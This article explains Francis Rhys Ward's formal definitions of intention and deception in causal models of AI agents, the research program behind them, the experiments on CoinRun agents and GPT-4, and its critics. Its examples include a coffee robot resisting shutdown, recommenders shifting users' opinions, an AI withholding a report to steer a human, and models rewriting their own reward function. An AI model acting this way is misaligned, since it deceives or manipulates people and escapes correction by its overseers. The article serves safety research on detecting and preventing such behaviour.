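# Francis Rhys Ward and the causal incentives research program: his definitions, their influence and their critics

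## What was the causal incentives program, and where does Ward fit in it?

The causal incentives program is a line of AI safety research that uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has reason to influence. It is based in the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members come from several universities and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Francis Rhys Ward belonged to the group as a doctoral student at Imperial College London. He used the group's models to define what it means for an AI system to intend an outcome or to deceive, neither of which its core papers had defined.

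The worry behind the program is that a system trained to maximise some measure of success may score higher by manipulating its users or avoiding correction. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting a formal theory, since training often shapes a system's incentives in ways that surprise its trainers.

### The working group

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls that he and Everitt were already discussing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models at FHI in 2019. The group's first four papers covered incentives, games with several players, the effect of human interference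 on learning algorithms, and reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that scores it.

The Causal Incentives Working Group says it aims to understand agents and their incentives "in order to design safe and fair AI ...". It looks more like a collaboration led from inside Google DeepMind than a department of the company. Everitt (2025) describes himself as a Google DeepMind researcher who leads the group, and Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists it among the company's safety teams. But a membership slide in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) shows thirteen people, only two of whom worked at Google DeepMind.

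### One agent and one decision

A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a drawing of one agent's choice and what that choice affects. Square nodes are decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise), and round nodes, called chance nodes, are everything else. Arrows show causal influence, and an arrow into a decision also shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

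Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner decides each morning whether to run (D). Running cleans the floor (X), and the robot gets reward (U) when its dirt sensor detects a clean floor. Running also makes a noise that wakes the neighbour (S), but the reward does not depend on the neighbour.

```
D ───> X ───> U
│
└────> S
```

The diagram shows only which things affect which. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM, adds a function for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the random inputs from outside the diagram. Suppose the brush works on nine days in ten. The floor ends up clean (X = 1) if the robot runs and the brush works, the reward U equals X, and there is noise whenever the robot runs. A setting is one complete outcome of the random inputs, here "the brush works" or "the brush fails". The decision gets a function only when the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing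 D from what it observes. The setting then determines every variable in the diagram, and one can calculate the effect of an intervention. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable is set. For example, if a visitor mops the floor, X becomes 1 whatever the robot does.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these models to define the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable if it could gain utility by influencing that variable through its decision. The formal definition rests on a slightly odd thought experiment. Let the agent follow an optimal policy and leave everything as it is except X, which takes the value it would have had under some decision d. The incentive exists if expected utility changes:

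`E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]`

Here o is what the agent has observed, and U(X_d) is the utility when X alone behaves as though the decision had been d. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy. The vacuum cleaner's best policy is to run, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. If the floor alone were as it would have been had the robot stayed in its dock, the expected reward would drop to 0, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive over the floor. If silence alone replaced the noise, the expected reward would stay at 0.9, so the robot has no such incentive over the noise, even though it wakes the neighbour every morning.

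The diagram alone is enough to determine whether an incentive of this kind is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from D through X to U. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is one, some choice of functions makes the two sides differ. A path therefore shows that the incentive is compatible with the diagram, but not that a particular system has the incentive or how strong it would be.

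The test is more useful on graphs where the answer is less obvious. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. A path therefore runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, and the system may gain by shifting those opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make the user easier to predict. The paper suggests instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's *original* opinions. That removes the path through the changed opinions and keeps the incentive to find content the user likes. It works only if the model's predictions reflect the user's opinions before earlier posts changed them.

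The paper's other three concepts are value of information (whether the agent would do better if it could observe the variable before choosing), value of control (whether it would do better if it could set the variable directly) and the response incentive (whether every optimal policy responds to changes in the variable). Value of control is closest to the instrumental control incentive, but it ignores whether the agent can influence the variable. For example, the recommender would gain from setting the user's original opinions, but its choice of posts cannot affect them. Everitt's first attempt at a theory, in 2019, had a similar fault because it counted events that the agent could not feasibly bring about. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a forerunner of the 2021 paper, introduced both control incentives and SCIMs to correct this fault.

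### Several agents

Deception involves at least two parties, so a theory of one agent making one decision could not describe it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the models to several agents. In its causal games, each decision and utility belongs to a particular player. A causal game becomes a structural causal game when the modeller also specifies the functions and random inputs. The diagrams are based on Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, whose arrows did not have to be causal and so could not in general be used to answer questions about interventions.

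Their running example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability in the worked version, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. With more than one player there is usually no single best policy, so the analyst looks for Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has several. In one kind, neither type of worker goes to university and the firm hires both, which gives the worker 5. In another, both types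 go, and the worker's average falls to 3.5.

In a game, the effect of an intervention can also depend on whether the players know about it, an issue that does not arise in a model without decision-makers. Suppose a lottery now decides who goes to university. If the firm learns of the lottery before setting its hiring policy, a degree no longer carries any information, so the firm's best response is to hire everyone, and the worker can expect 4.25. If the lottery is secret and the firm has already decided to hire only graduates, the worker can expect 1.75. Hammond and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

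They represent the difference with a mechanised causal graph, which adds a second layer to the original graph. Each variable gets an extra parent node for the rule that governs it, which is a set of probabilities for a chance variable and a policy for a decision. Arrows between these extra nodes show which rules an agent takes into account when it chooses its own. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the extra nodes and can therefore change the agents' policies. A post-policy intervention changes the variable itself without affecting the policies.

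### What counts as an agent

Up to this point, the modeller has to decide by hand which nodes are decisions and which agent makes them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that modellers often just assume the answer, and that a mistake can undermine the safety analysis that follows. They proposed a definition that can be tested by experiment: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would set a different one if it knew that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

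Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and finding it is worth 1 (U). Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also switch if that probability stayed at 0.9 but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

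In the mechanised causal graph, these experiments appear as two arrows into the mouse's policy, one from the rule for the cheese and one from the rule for the ice. A further experiment distinguishes them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. It still responds to the rule for the cheese, which has no downstream effects to cut. Kenton and colleagues call this second kind of arrow terminal. They classify a variable as a decision if its rule receives a terminal arrow and as a utility if its rule sends one. They prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention.

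This test works only if the mouse knows about the change. The mouse might learn of it by playing the game many times with the cheese in its new place. If somebody moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled its habits, the mouse can't adapt, and the experiment doesn't show whether it is an agent.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on exactly as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that designed it* does adapt, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. They concede that having to consider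 a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it is correct, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

### Ward's place in the program

Ward wrote none of these three core papers. His student page at the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, *Francis Rhys Ward*, lists a mathematics degree from Cardiff, a master's in artificial intelligence from Imperial and a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he studied the incentives AI agents may have to manipulate humans and one another. By then he was working on his doctorate under supervisors at Imperial. The group's slides list him as a member in July 2023, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) still lists him the following May. He has since become research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward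 (Rhys)*.

Ward's first contribution was *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, July 2022), which extended the 2021 incentive concepts to several agents and defined an incentive to deceive. His co-authors, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli, were both at Imperial. Later that year, Ward's workshop paper *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2022) turned to defining deception itself. A conference abstract, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), followed. Everitt joined as a co-author for the full treatment, "Honesty Is the Best Policy", which appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year. The work on intention became a separate paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, May 2024). Other researchers already treated this work as part of the toolkit. For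 example, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) cites Ward for using these models to study deception and Kenton for using them to find agents.

Ward's definition of intention fills a gap in the older concepts. An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem and does not explain any particular choice. The recommender has one over its user's opinions if those opinions make some difference to expected clicks under every optimal policy, even if it would have picked the same posts without that difference. Everitt and colleagues were aware of this. They noted that a 2015 account of intention by Max Kleiman-Weiner and others was more refined than their own concept, because it picked out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but they thought it was not properly formalised. The definition in *Discovering Agents* gets closer because it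 is based on what a system would adapt to, but it identifies what an agent values without identifying which outcome was the reason for a given choice. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and they show that the path test from D through X to U also applies to intention.

The same problem was more acute for deception. The 2022 definition deliberately left out beliefs and intentions, because attributing them to machines is contentious. As a result, it also covers an AI that deceives a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and one that denies a human access to information that the AI doesn't have. People may well want protection from both, but neither system need have misled anyone on purpose, and the causal models could not yet distinguish intentional from unintentional deception.

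## How do Ward's definitions get from incentives to intention and deception?

Ward wanted to formalise a standard philosophical definition, on which deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one does not share. To do this, he needed an account of intention that works for machines and a substitute for belief that an observer can test. Ward and colleagues had suggested this approach in 2022, at the end of their paper on the incentive to deceive. The fullest account of intention appeared in 2024, a year after the definition of deception that relies on it, and the two are not fully compatible.

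### Aims and side effects

Ward and colleagues begin *The Reasons that Agents Act* with a test for intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the damage to his garage costs him 4, so the fire leaves him 6 better off than doing nothing. If he were certain to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would not set the fire, so he intended to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

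Ward's definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. A person who blows up a plane for the insurance indirectly intends murder, even if the bomber gains nothing from the deaths. Leaving out indirect intent limits the definition's use in safety work, because a system that knowingly harms people as a by-product of its plan does not intend the harm under Ward's definition.

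Under Ward's definition, an agent also intends the means to its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to acquire beans, work an espresso machine and resist being switched off. If it were certain to stay on, it could stop resisting and lose nothing, so it intends to stay on. Safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals and worry about them because they can arise from a harmless final goal.

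### The formal definition

The formal version compares the policy the agent followed, π, with an alternative π̂ from a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. Its central condition is an inequality:

`E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U_(Y_π|W) ]`

The left side is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy, π. The right side is its expected utility under the alternative, π̂, except that in the settings W the variables Y take the values they would have had under π. If the right side is at least as large, the agent would have lost nothing by switching to π̂ if those outcomes were guaranteed, so securing them was its reason for choosing π over π̂. Ward and colleagues also require Y and W to be minimal, so that removing anything from them makes the inequality fail.

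Y has to be a set because people often act for several reasons at once. In the paper's example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and her donation also signs her up for a newsletter. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 4, so donating is worth 5 overall. If any one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 3, so no single benefit passes the plain test. If any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6, which is more than donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Adding the newsletter to a set never affects whether the inequality holds, so minimality excludes it.

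The settings matter when the outcome sometimes happens by chance, whatever the agent does. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that earns reward whenever its user watches something. The user occasionally falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. If the definition fixed "the user watches" in every setting, the recommender would seem to intend the viewing of a sleeping user, which it cannot affect. The inequality still holds without the settings in which the user is asleep, so minimality removes them, and the recommender intends only the viewing that its choices cause.

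The minimality condition can give absurd results, a problem already present in the theory that Ward adapted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying has a utility of −1, and the grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying yields 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and idleness would yield 20. If only the job were guaranteed, idleness would yield 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, so minimality excludes the job, and the definition absurdly implies that she does not intend to get one. Ward's definition keeps the minimality condition and gives the same answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is to add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment,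 which makes the grades purely a means, and the job then counts as intended. What an agent intends under these definitions therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the situation into variables.

What an agent intends also depends on the reference set, the alternatives its choice is compared with, which is another idea Ward took from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In one of their cases, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a second job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This seems to match how people talk about reasons, but it means that two analysts who agree on everything a machine did can still disagree about its intentions if they use different reference sets.

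### How intention relates to the older concepts

The path test that Everitt and colleagues had proved for the instrumental control incentive also applies to intention. A diagram allows an intended outcome of X if and only if it has a path from the decision through X to utility. To show that such a path is sufficient, Ward and colleagues let each variable on it copy the one before, so that utility depends entirely on X and X entirely on the decision. In the garage diagram, no arrow leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so the diagram alone rules out an intention to destroy the car.

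The two concepts still differ when the example is given numbers. Suppose Bob keeps an uninsured bicycle worth 1 in the garage, so that the fire now leaves him only 5 better off. If the bicycle alone had survived, he would be 6 better off. Because the bicycle's survival changes his expected utility, he has an instrumental control incentive over it by the formal definition. But he would still have burned the garage if the bicycle were certain to be lost anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the bicycle. The incentive means that his influence over the bicycle matters to him, for better or worse, while intention covers only the outcomes he lit the fire to bring about.

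Ward and colleagues also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, some other decision available to it would have led to a different outcome. It follows that an agent cannot intend what it believes it cannot affect. The agent's model may be mistaken. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he killed his uncle but did not intend to do it that way.

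Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's theory lacks this guarantee. It first identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, much as Ward does, and then adds that the agent intends the best outcome of those variables that it considers possible. Suppose the recommender would do best if its user fell asleep with the app on. The theory then implies that the recommender intends this outcome, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the ordinary viewing it works to produce. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the "best outcome" rule and identifying the particular outcomes, in particular settings, that gave the agent its reason for acting.

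Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought it odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends a cure when the operation has a 30% chance of success, and suggested "hopes" as the better word. Ward takes the opposite view. If a surgical robot operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, and the patient survives against the odds, he holds that the robot intentionally caused the survival, though it would not have intended the death if the patient had died. That seems right for surgery, and it stops an agent from escaping blame by choosing methods that seldom work. But the same reasoning makes a lottery win intentional, which is harder to accept.

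### Inferring intention from behaviour

Applying the inequality requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to extract from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a second definition, behavioural intention. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and fixing fewer outcomes or settings would not have been enough to change it, the system behaviourally intended that outcome. The observer does not need to know the system's goals. The test builds on the definition of an agent by Kenton and colleagues, using the general capacity to adapt to identify what a system intended.

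The behavioural and subjective notions of intention coincide under two assumptions. The first is that the system chooses an optimal policy after every possible intervention. The second is that it keeps its original policy only if that policy earns strictly more than the alternative, and so switches when the two tie. Without the second assumption, a system could keep its original policy out of habit after it already had the outcome it intended, and its behaviour would not reveal that intention.

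Both assumptions are demanding, and without them almost anything that reacts to a change can count as having an intention under the behavioural notion. Ward and colleagues accept this, and consider the notion more appropriate the closer a system comes to being a rational agent. The observer's causal model also has to match the system's. Someone who watched Louis's accident, knowing who the pedestrian was, could easily think it was intentional. Experiments are needed to determine whether systems such as GPT-4 come close enough to meeting these conditions.

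### Belief and deception

In their 2023 abstract, Ward and colleagues similarly define belief in terms of behaviour. Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means acting as though one knew it to be true, but the abstract uses acceptance for both. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition were true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition were false. To check this, the modeller adds an arrow that lets the agent observe whether the proposition is true, and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the arrow.

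*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the definitions from Ward's full 2023 paper and some of their consequences. Under these definitions, an agent cannot believe a proposition and its negation at once, and it cannot have a false belief about something it observes directly. If an agent would act the same way whether a proposition were true or false, its behaviour does not reveal what it believes about that proposition.

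With these pieces in place, the abstract defines deception by three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

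In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares this equilibrium with an honest policy, in which the signaller defends when strong and retreats when weak. The signaller's payoffs are as follows.

| Signaller's policy | Target's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Expected payoff |
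|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Attack only after a retreat | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | Attack only after a retreat | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest | Never attack (guaranteed) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Bluffing earns the signaller 0.1 more than honesty. If non-attack were guaranteed, honesty would earn more, 3.0 against 2.9, so the signaller bluffs in order to prevent an attack. Under the 2024 definition, it intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak, because a strong signaller that played honestly would defend and avoid attack anyway.

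The other two conditions also hold when the signaller is weak, so it deceives the target. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back as it would if it knew the signaller were strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller were weak. By the acceptance test, the signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

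Ward and colleagues use two further cases to show what the conditions exclude. In one, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and gives the recipient a false belief. The sender meant to influence the recipient's course but did not intend this result, so the first condition fails. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player now has a false belief. But the umpire acts as though the ball were in and would have called it out had they known it was out, so they believe the call and the third condition fails.

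The new conditions also change the verdict on one of the two awkward cases from 2022. In that case, an AI reports the location of a diamond in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, because it is rewarded only for accuracy. The operator's decision does not affect that reward, so the AI cannot intend the decision, and the case no longer counts as deception. In the other case, an AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent a launch and withholds an intelligence report it has not read. Without the report, the human assumes that no attack is coming. If an attack is coming, all three conditions hold: the AI withheld the report to prevent a launch, the human has a false belief, and nothing in the AI's behaviour shows that it shares that belief. Ward and colleagues had expected in 2022 that a definition based on honesty would exclude this pattern, but the 2023 conditions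 do not.

### Where the definitions come under strain

The war game exposes a difficulty with the acceptance test for belief. The signaller observes its own type, so a weak signaller knows, in the ordinary sense, that it is weak. But it defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the acceptance test it believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong. It meets the third condition because its behaviour reveals no belief about its type. A salesman who sincerely thinks his product is safe, but would call it safe regardless, would also meet the condition. This result is defensible, since people may want protection from machines that are indifferent to the truth as well as from liars, but the condition then covers more than saying what one believes to be false.

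Small changes in the wording also affect what counts as deception. When Starace and colleagues adapt the third condition to algorithms, they add that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. Under that version, Ward's central example would no longer be deception, because the weak signaller would also defend if it were strong.

The definition also does not require S to have caused T's false belief. The first condition requires S to intend T's decision, and the second requires only that T have a false belief. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a coat to make a customer buy it. The customer wrongly thinks, for reasons of their own, that the coat is waterproof, and would not buy it otherwise. If the shop would have cut the price either way, all three conditions hold, although the shop has done nothing to mislead anyone.

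The 2023 abstract also uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule for intention, which the 2024 paper rejects. Under this rule, an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. The rule works in the war game, where the best outcome for the signaller is also the one its bluff secures. But suppose the target occasionally surrendered for unrelated reasons, and the signaller liked that even better. The signaller would then intend only the surrender, so a bluff that merely prevented an attack would fail the first condition and not count as deception. Sahbane and colleagues, writing the same year, avoid this problem by requiring the signaller to intentionally cause the target's decision, as do Starace and colleagues in their restatement of the full paper.

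The theorems are harder to apply to deception, which involves at least two agents, each with a decision. Ward and colleagues restrict the 2024 theory to a single decision and leave the extension to future work. Starace and colleagues report that the full 2023 paper, which deals with games, establishes two of the results: an agent cannot intend what it cannot influence, and its action is an actual cause of what it intends. The 2024 paper proves the path test and the match between behavioural and subjective intention only for a single decision.

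One way to avoid this problem is to hold the target's policy fixed, as the table does, so that the signaller faces an ordinary one-decision problem. This is reasonable if the target never adapts. If it does adapt, the effect of guaranteeing an outcome can depend on whether the target knows about the guarantee. Hammond and colleagues call the intervention pre-policy if the target knows and post-policy if it doesn't.

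## How have the definitions been tested, and who has built on them?

Ward and his co-authors have tried out the definition of intention on video-game agents and GPT-4, and the definition of deception on two small games. These demonstrations show how to apply the definitions, but they are too small to show how often the definitions give the right answer. One later group has used Ward's definition of deception as the basis for a scheme for classifying deception research. Other researchers cite him in passing, or define deception without mentioning intention.

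### Agents that chase a coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs right, past enemies and obstacles, to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, so an agent trained on the standard levels might learn to get the coin or just to reach the end. In 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out which the agent had learned. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in varied places went for it wherever it was.

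Ward and colleagues reinterpret these results as a test of behavioural intention. When the coin was directly in front of the standard agent, the agent was almost certain to get it, but still ran to the end. They conclude that this agent did not intend to get the coin. The agents with more varied training stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of them, so by the same test these agents did intend to get it.

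The verdict on the standard agent is weaker than it seems, because guaranteeing one outcome shows only whether that outcome was a sufficient reason by itself. For example, Alice would still have given to charity if her tax deduction alone had been guaranteed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible.

The verdict on the other agents has a different weakness. The definition depends on what an agent would do if it were certain to get the coin whatever it did. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because an agent with a coin directly in front of it still has to pick it up. One could say that these agents followed a single unchanging rule, "go to the coin", which produced different movements on different levels. That is still good evidence that they were pursuing the coin.

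### GPT-4 and the guaranteed outcome

Ward and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. They gave it a prompt, changed the prompt so that some outcome was guaranteed, and compared the replies. If the meaning of the reply changed, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the outcome. They argue that GPT-4 is roughly the kind of system their theorem about behavioural intention applies to, because it adapts to its prompt across a wide range of tasks.

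In one prompt, a user feared they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek medical help.

In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user's question already suggested a banana but kept hinting if the question suggested an apple, which shows that it did not drop its hints merely because the user had named a fruit. In a further version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and, once that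 worked, moved on to "banana". This fits the idea that an agent intends the means to its goal, though the prompt nearly spelled out the plan.

In a third case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the user named the thing and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the user already had that knowledge, the definition, taken literally, has the troubling implication that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make it.

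Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The verdict is wrong if GPT-4 did not recognise the purpose of the instructions until the user named it, just as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. It may be right if GPT-4 understood the text all along and the extra sentence shifted the balance between two aims of its training, being helpful and being harmless.

On either reading, the added sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 knew or how it weighed its aims. The same could be true of the heart attack case, where news of the ambulance may have made the question about aspirin seem safer to answer. The direction of the change is also odd, because a system that wanted the user to have the knowledge would have had nothing more to gain by translating, but no reason to refuse either. Under the behavioural definition, this difference does not matter, because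 any change of policy counts.

Each of these cases is a single example, and Ward and colleagues report no rates. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a changed reply could be due to chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured the effect of this randomness in two models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. Asked about the contents of an equipment log, the models sometimes gave a false answer even when they had assigned a higher probability to the true one. When random selection could produce the false answer, it did so about one time in five. A convincing test of intention would therefore need to collect many replies to each prompt or examine the probabilities directly.

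### Training an agent not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition of deception to stop an agent from learning deceptive policies. They compared two methods, path-specific objectives and shielding, in two games where the target's policy was fixed.

Path-specific objectives, a method from earlier work by Sebastian Farquhar and others, remove the path through which an agent could benefit from deception. In the war game, that path is the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. The trainer deletes it, so the target's choice doesn't depend on the signal during training. The signaller can then gain only the payoff for acting according to its type, so it learns the honest policy.

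Shielding checks the policies without changing the arrows. It starts from a policy known to be honest. When the learner finds a better policy, a program tests the conditions for deception in every setting of the game, using the current policy as the alternative that the definition of intention requires. If the program finds no deception, the new policy replaces the current one.

The other game shows the drawback of deleting the arrow. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report to the target, who then guesses the number. The signaller usually does best when the guess is right. But one time in ten it does better if the target guesses the next number up (with 0 following 2), so it then gains by misreporting. The target should trust the report anyway, because its guess will then be right at least nine times in ten, while a blind guess would be right one time in three.

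In this game, the signaller can affect its payoff only by influencing the target. Once the trainer deletes the arrow between them, every policy earns the same payoff, so the signaller has nothing to learn. Deleting the arrow prevents honest communication as well as deception.

| Method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive; highest payoff | Deceptive; highest payoff |
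| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive; best honest payoff | Not deceptive; learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Not deceptive; best honest payoff | Not deceptive; best honest payoff |

The shield rejects any policy that meets the definition of deception, so it was expected to prevent deception. It is more informative that the learner still found the best honest policy. But the evidence for shielding's advantage over path-specific objectives comes from a single game, in which the signaller had no other way to earn anything.

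Sahbane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and say that the best policies in both games are easy to work out without training an agent. Checking every setting might be impossible in a realistic problem, so they suggest checking a random sample. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from, and they do not know how reliably it would lead to good policies. The program checks for deception about only one proposition, which the designer has to specify, so an agent could pass the check while deceiving the target about something else.

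### A scheme built on Ward's definition

Starace and colleagues use Ward's definition to decide which projects fall under their scheme for grading the risks of research on deceptive AI. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive systems from the market but exempts research, and they want to fill that gap. Their scheme has four levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A project gets a score on each of five scales, such as the severity of the possible harm and how easily people could undo it, and its highest score determines its level. For example, an agent that bluffs at Liar's Poker is at level 1, while a system that words legislation to conceal corporate interests is at level 4.

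They chose Ward's definition because it concerns behaviour, gives researchers something to test by intervention, and does not require a lie. The last point matters for their own research, in which they built a deceptive character for a text-based game and had it mislead language models standing in for human players. In 95.8% of cases, its deception relied on misdirection, such as true statements with a misleading emphasis, rather than outright falsehoods, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of it.

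However, Starace and colleagues apply intention to an algorithm's design. They ask whether its architecture was chosen in order to cause the outcome, rather than testing what the system would do. This works for their game character, which they built to mislead. It works less well for another of their case studies, in which language models trained on milder forms of cheating rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. The design does not explain this behaviour, but one could in principle run Ward's own test on the trained models.

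Judging intent by design also makes the entry test depend on the designers' purposes, which fits poorly with the scheme's main principle of classifying research by what it could enable and not by what the researchers intend. The eight case studies provide little evidence that the definition works in practice, because Starace and colleagues judged from published papers that each system met it and did not run the interventions themselves.

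### Other responses to the definition

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people would not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where Ward has also worked. They criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having unclear theories and describing models in overly human terms. They single out the formal definition of deception in Ward's 2023 NeurIPS paper as an example of better practice on the last point.

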